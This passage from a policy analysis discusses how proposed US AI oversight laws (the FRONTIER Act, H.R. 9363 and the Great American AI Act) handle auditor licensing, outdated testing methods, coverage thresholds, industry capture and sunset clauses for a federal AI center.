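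### Frozen tests, public distrust and sunset clauses

Groups that invest early in a testing method may later defend it against a better one. In the example, an auditor with $6 million invested in the center's current methods would have a reason to argue that they still worked. That would be a serious problem because tests in this field go out of date quickly.

The FRONTIER Act tries to keep audit methods current. Auditors would have to explain how their methods would keep up with new models, and the under secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence when technology had made those methods obsolete. The threat of losing their licences might make auditors fight harder to have old methods declared current. It might be better to retire tests on announced dates and license firms for their ability to learn new ones.

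The act applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation and, for most duties, to companies above certain levels of revenue and AI spending. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train and they fell below the thresholds, only Congress could bring them under the law.

A body that pleases industry may also lose public support. H.R. 9363 requires the center to consult AI developers before publishing standards but gives consumer and labour groups no similar right. Civil society organisations, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the Great American AI Act for overriding state laws, Cybersecurity Dive reported. These groups are small compared with the developers, but they have the clearest interest in seeing failures published. If they think the center serves industry, it may keep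 its budget but have nobody to object when it stops publishing reports. The Senate bill's consortium, which includes civil society, would at least give them regular contact with NIST.

A sunset clause lets opponents end an institution by blocking its renewal in either chamber, whereas they would have to pass a law to abolish a permanent one. The clause also gives supporters a deadline, which may persuade them to organise. Among the New Deal organisations, neither effect was clearly stronger.

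Whether companies defend an institution when it comes up for renewal probably depends largely on what else expires with it. The drug companies return to Congress every five years because they would lose their review deadlines if the fee law lapsed. The Great American AI Act's limits on state laws would also end after three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers would have to ask Congress to extend those limits just as the center needed renewal, and the center's supporters could insist on extending both together. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws never expire, so developers would not need to return to Congress to keep them.

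The expiration date matters too. If Congress had passed the Great American AI Act on the example's timetable, the center would expire in July 2030, 18 months into the new president's term. H.R. 9363 would keep it open until July 2032. By then, the auditors and insurers in the example would each have enough at stake to defend it without the other's help.
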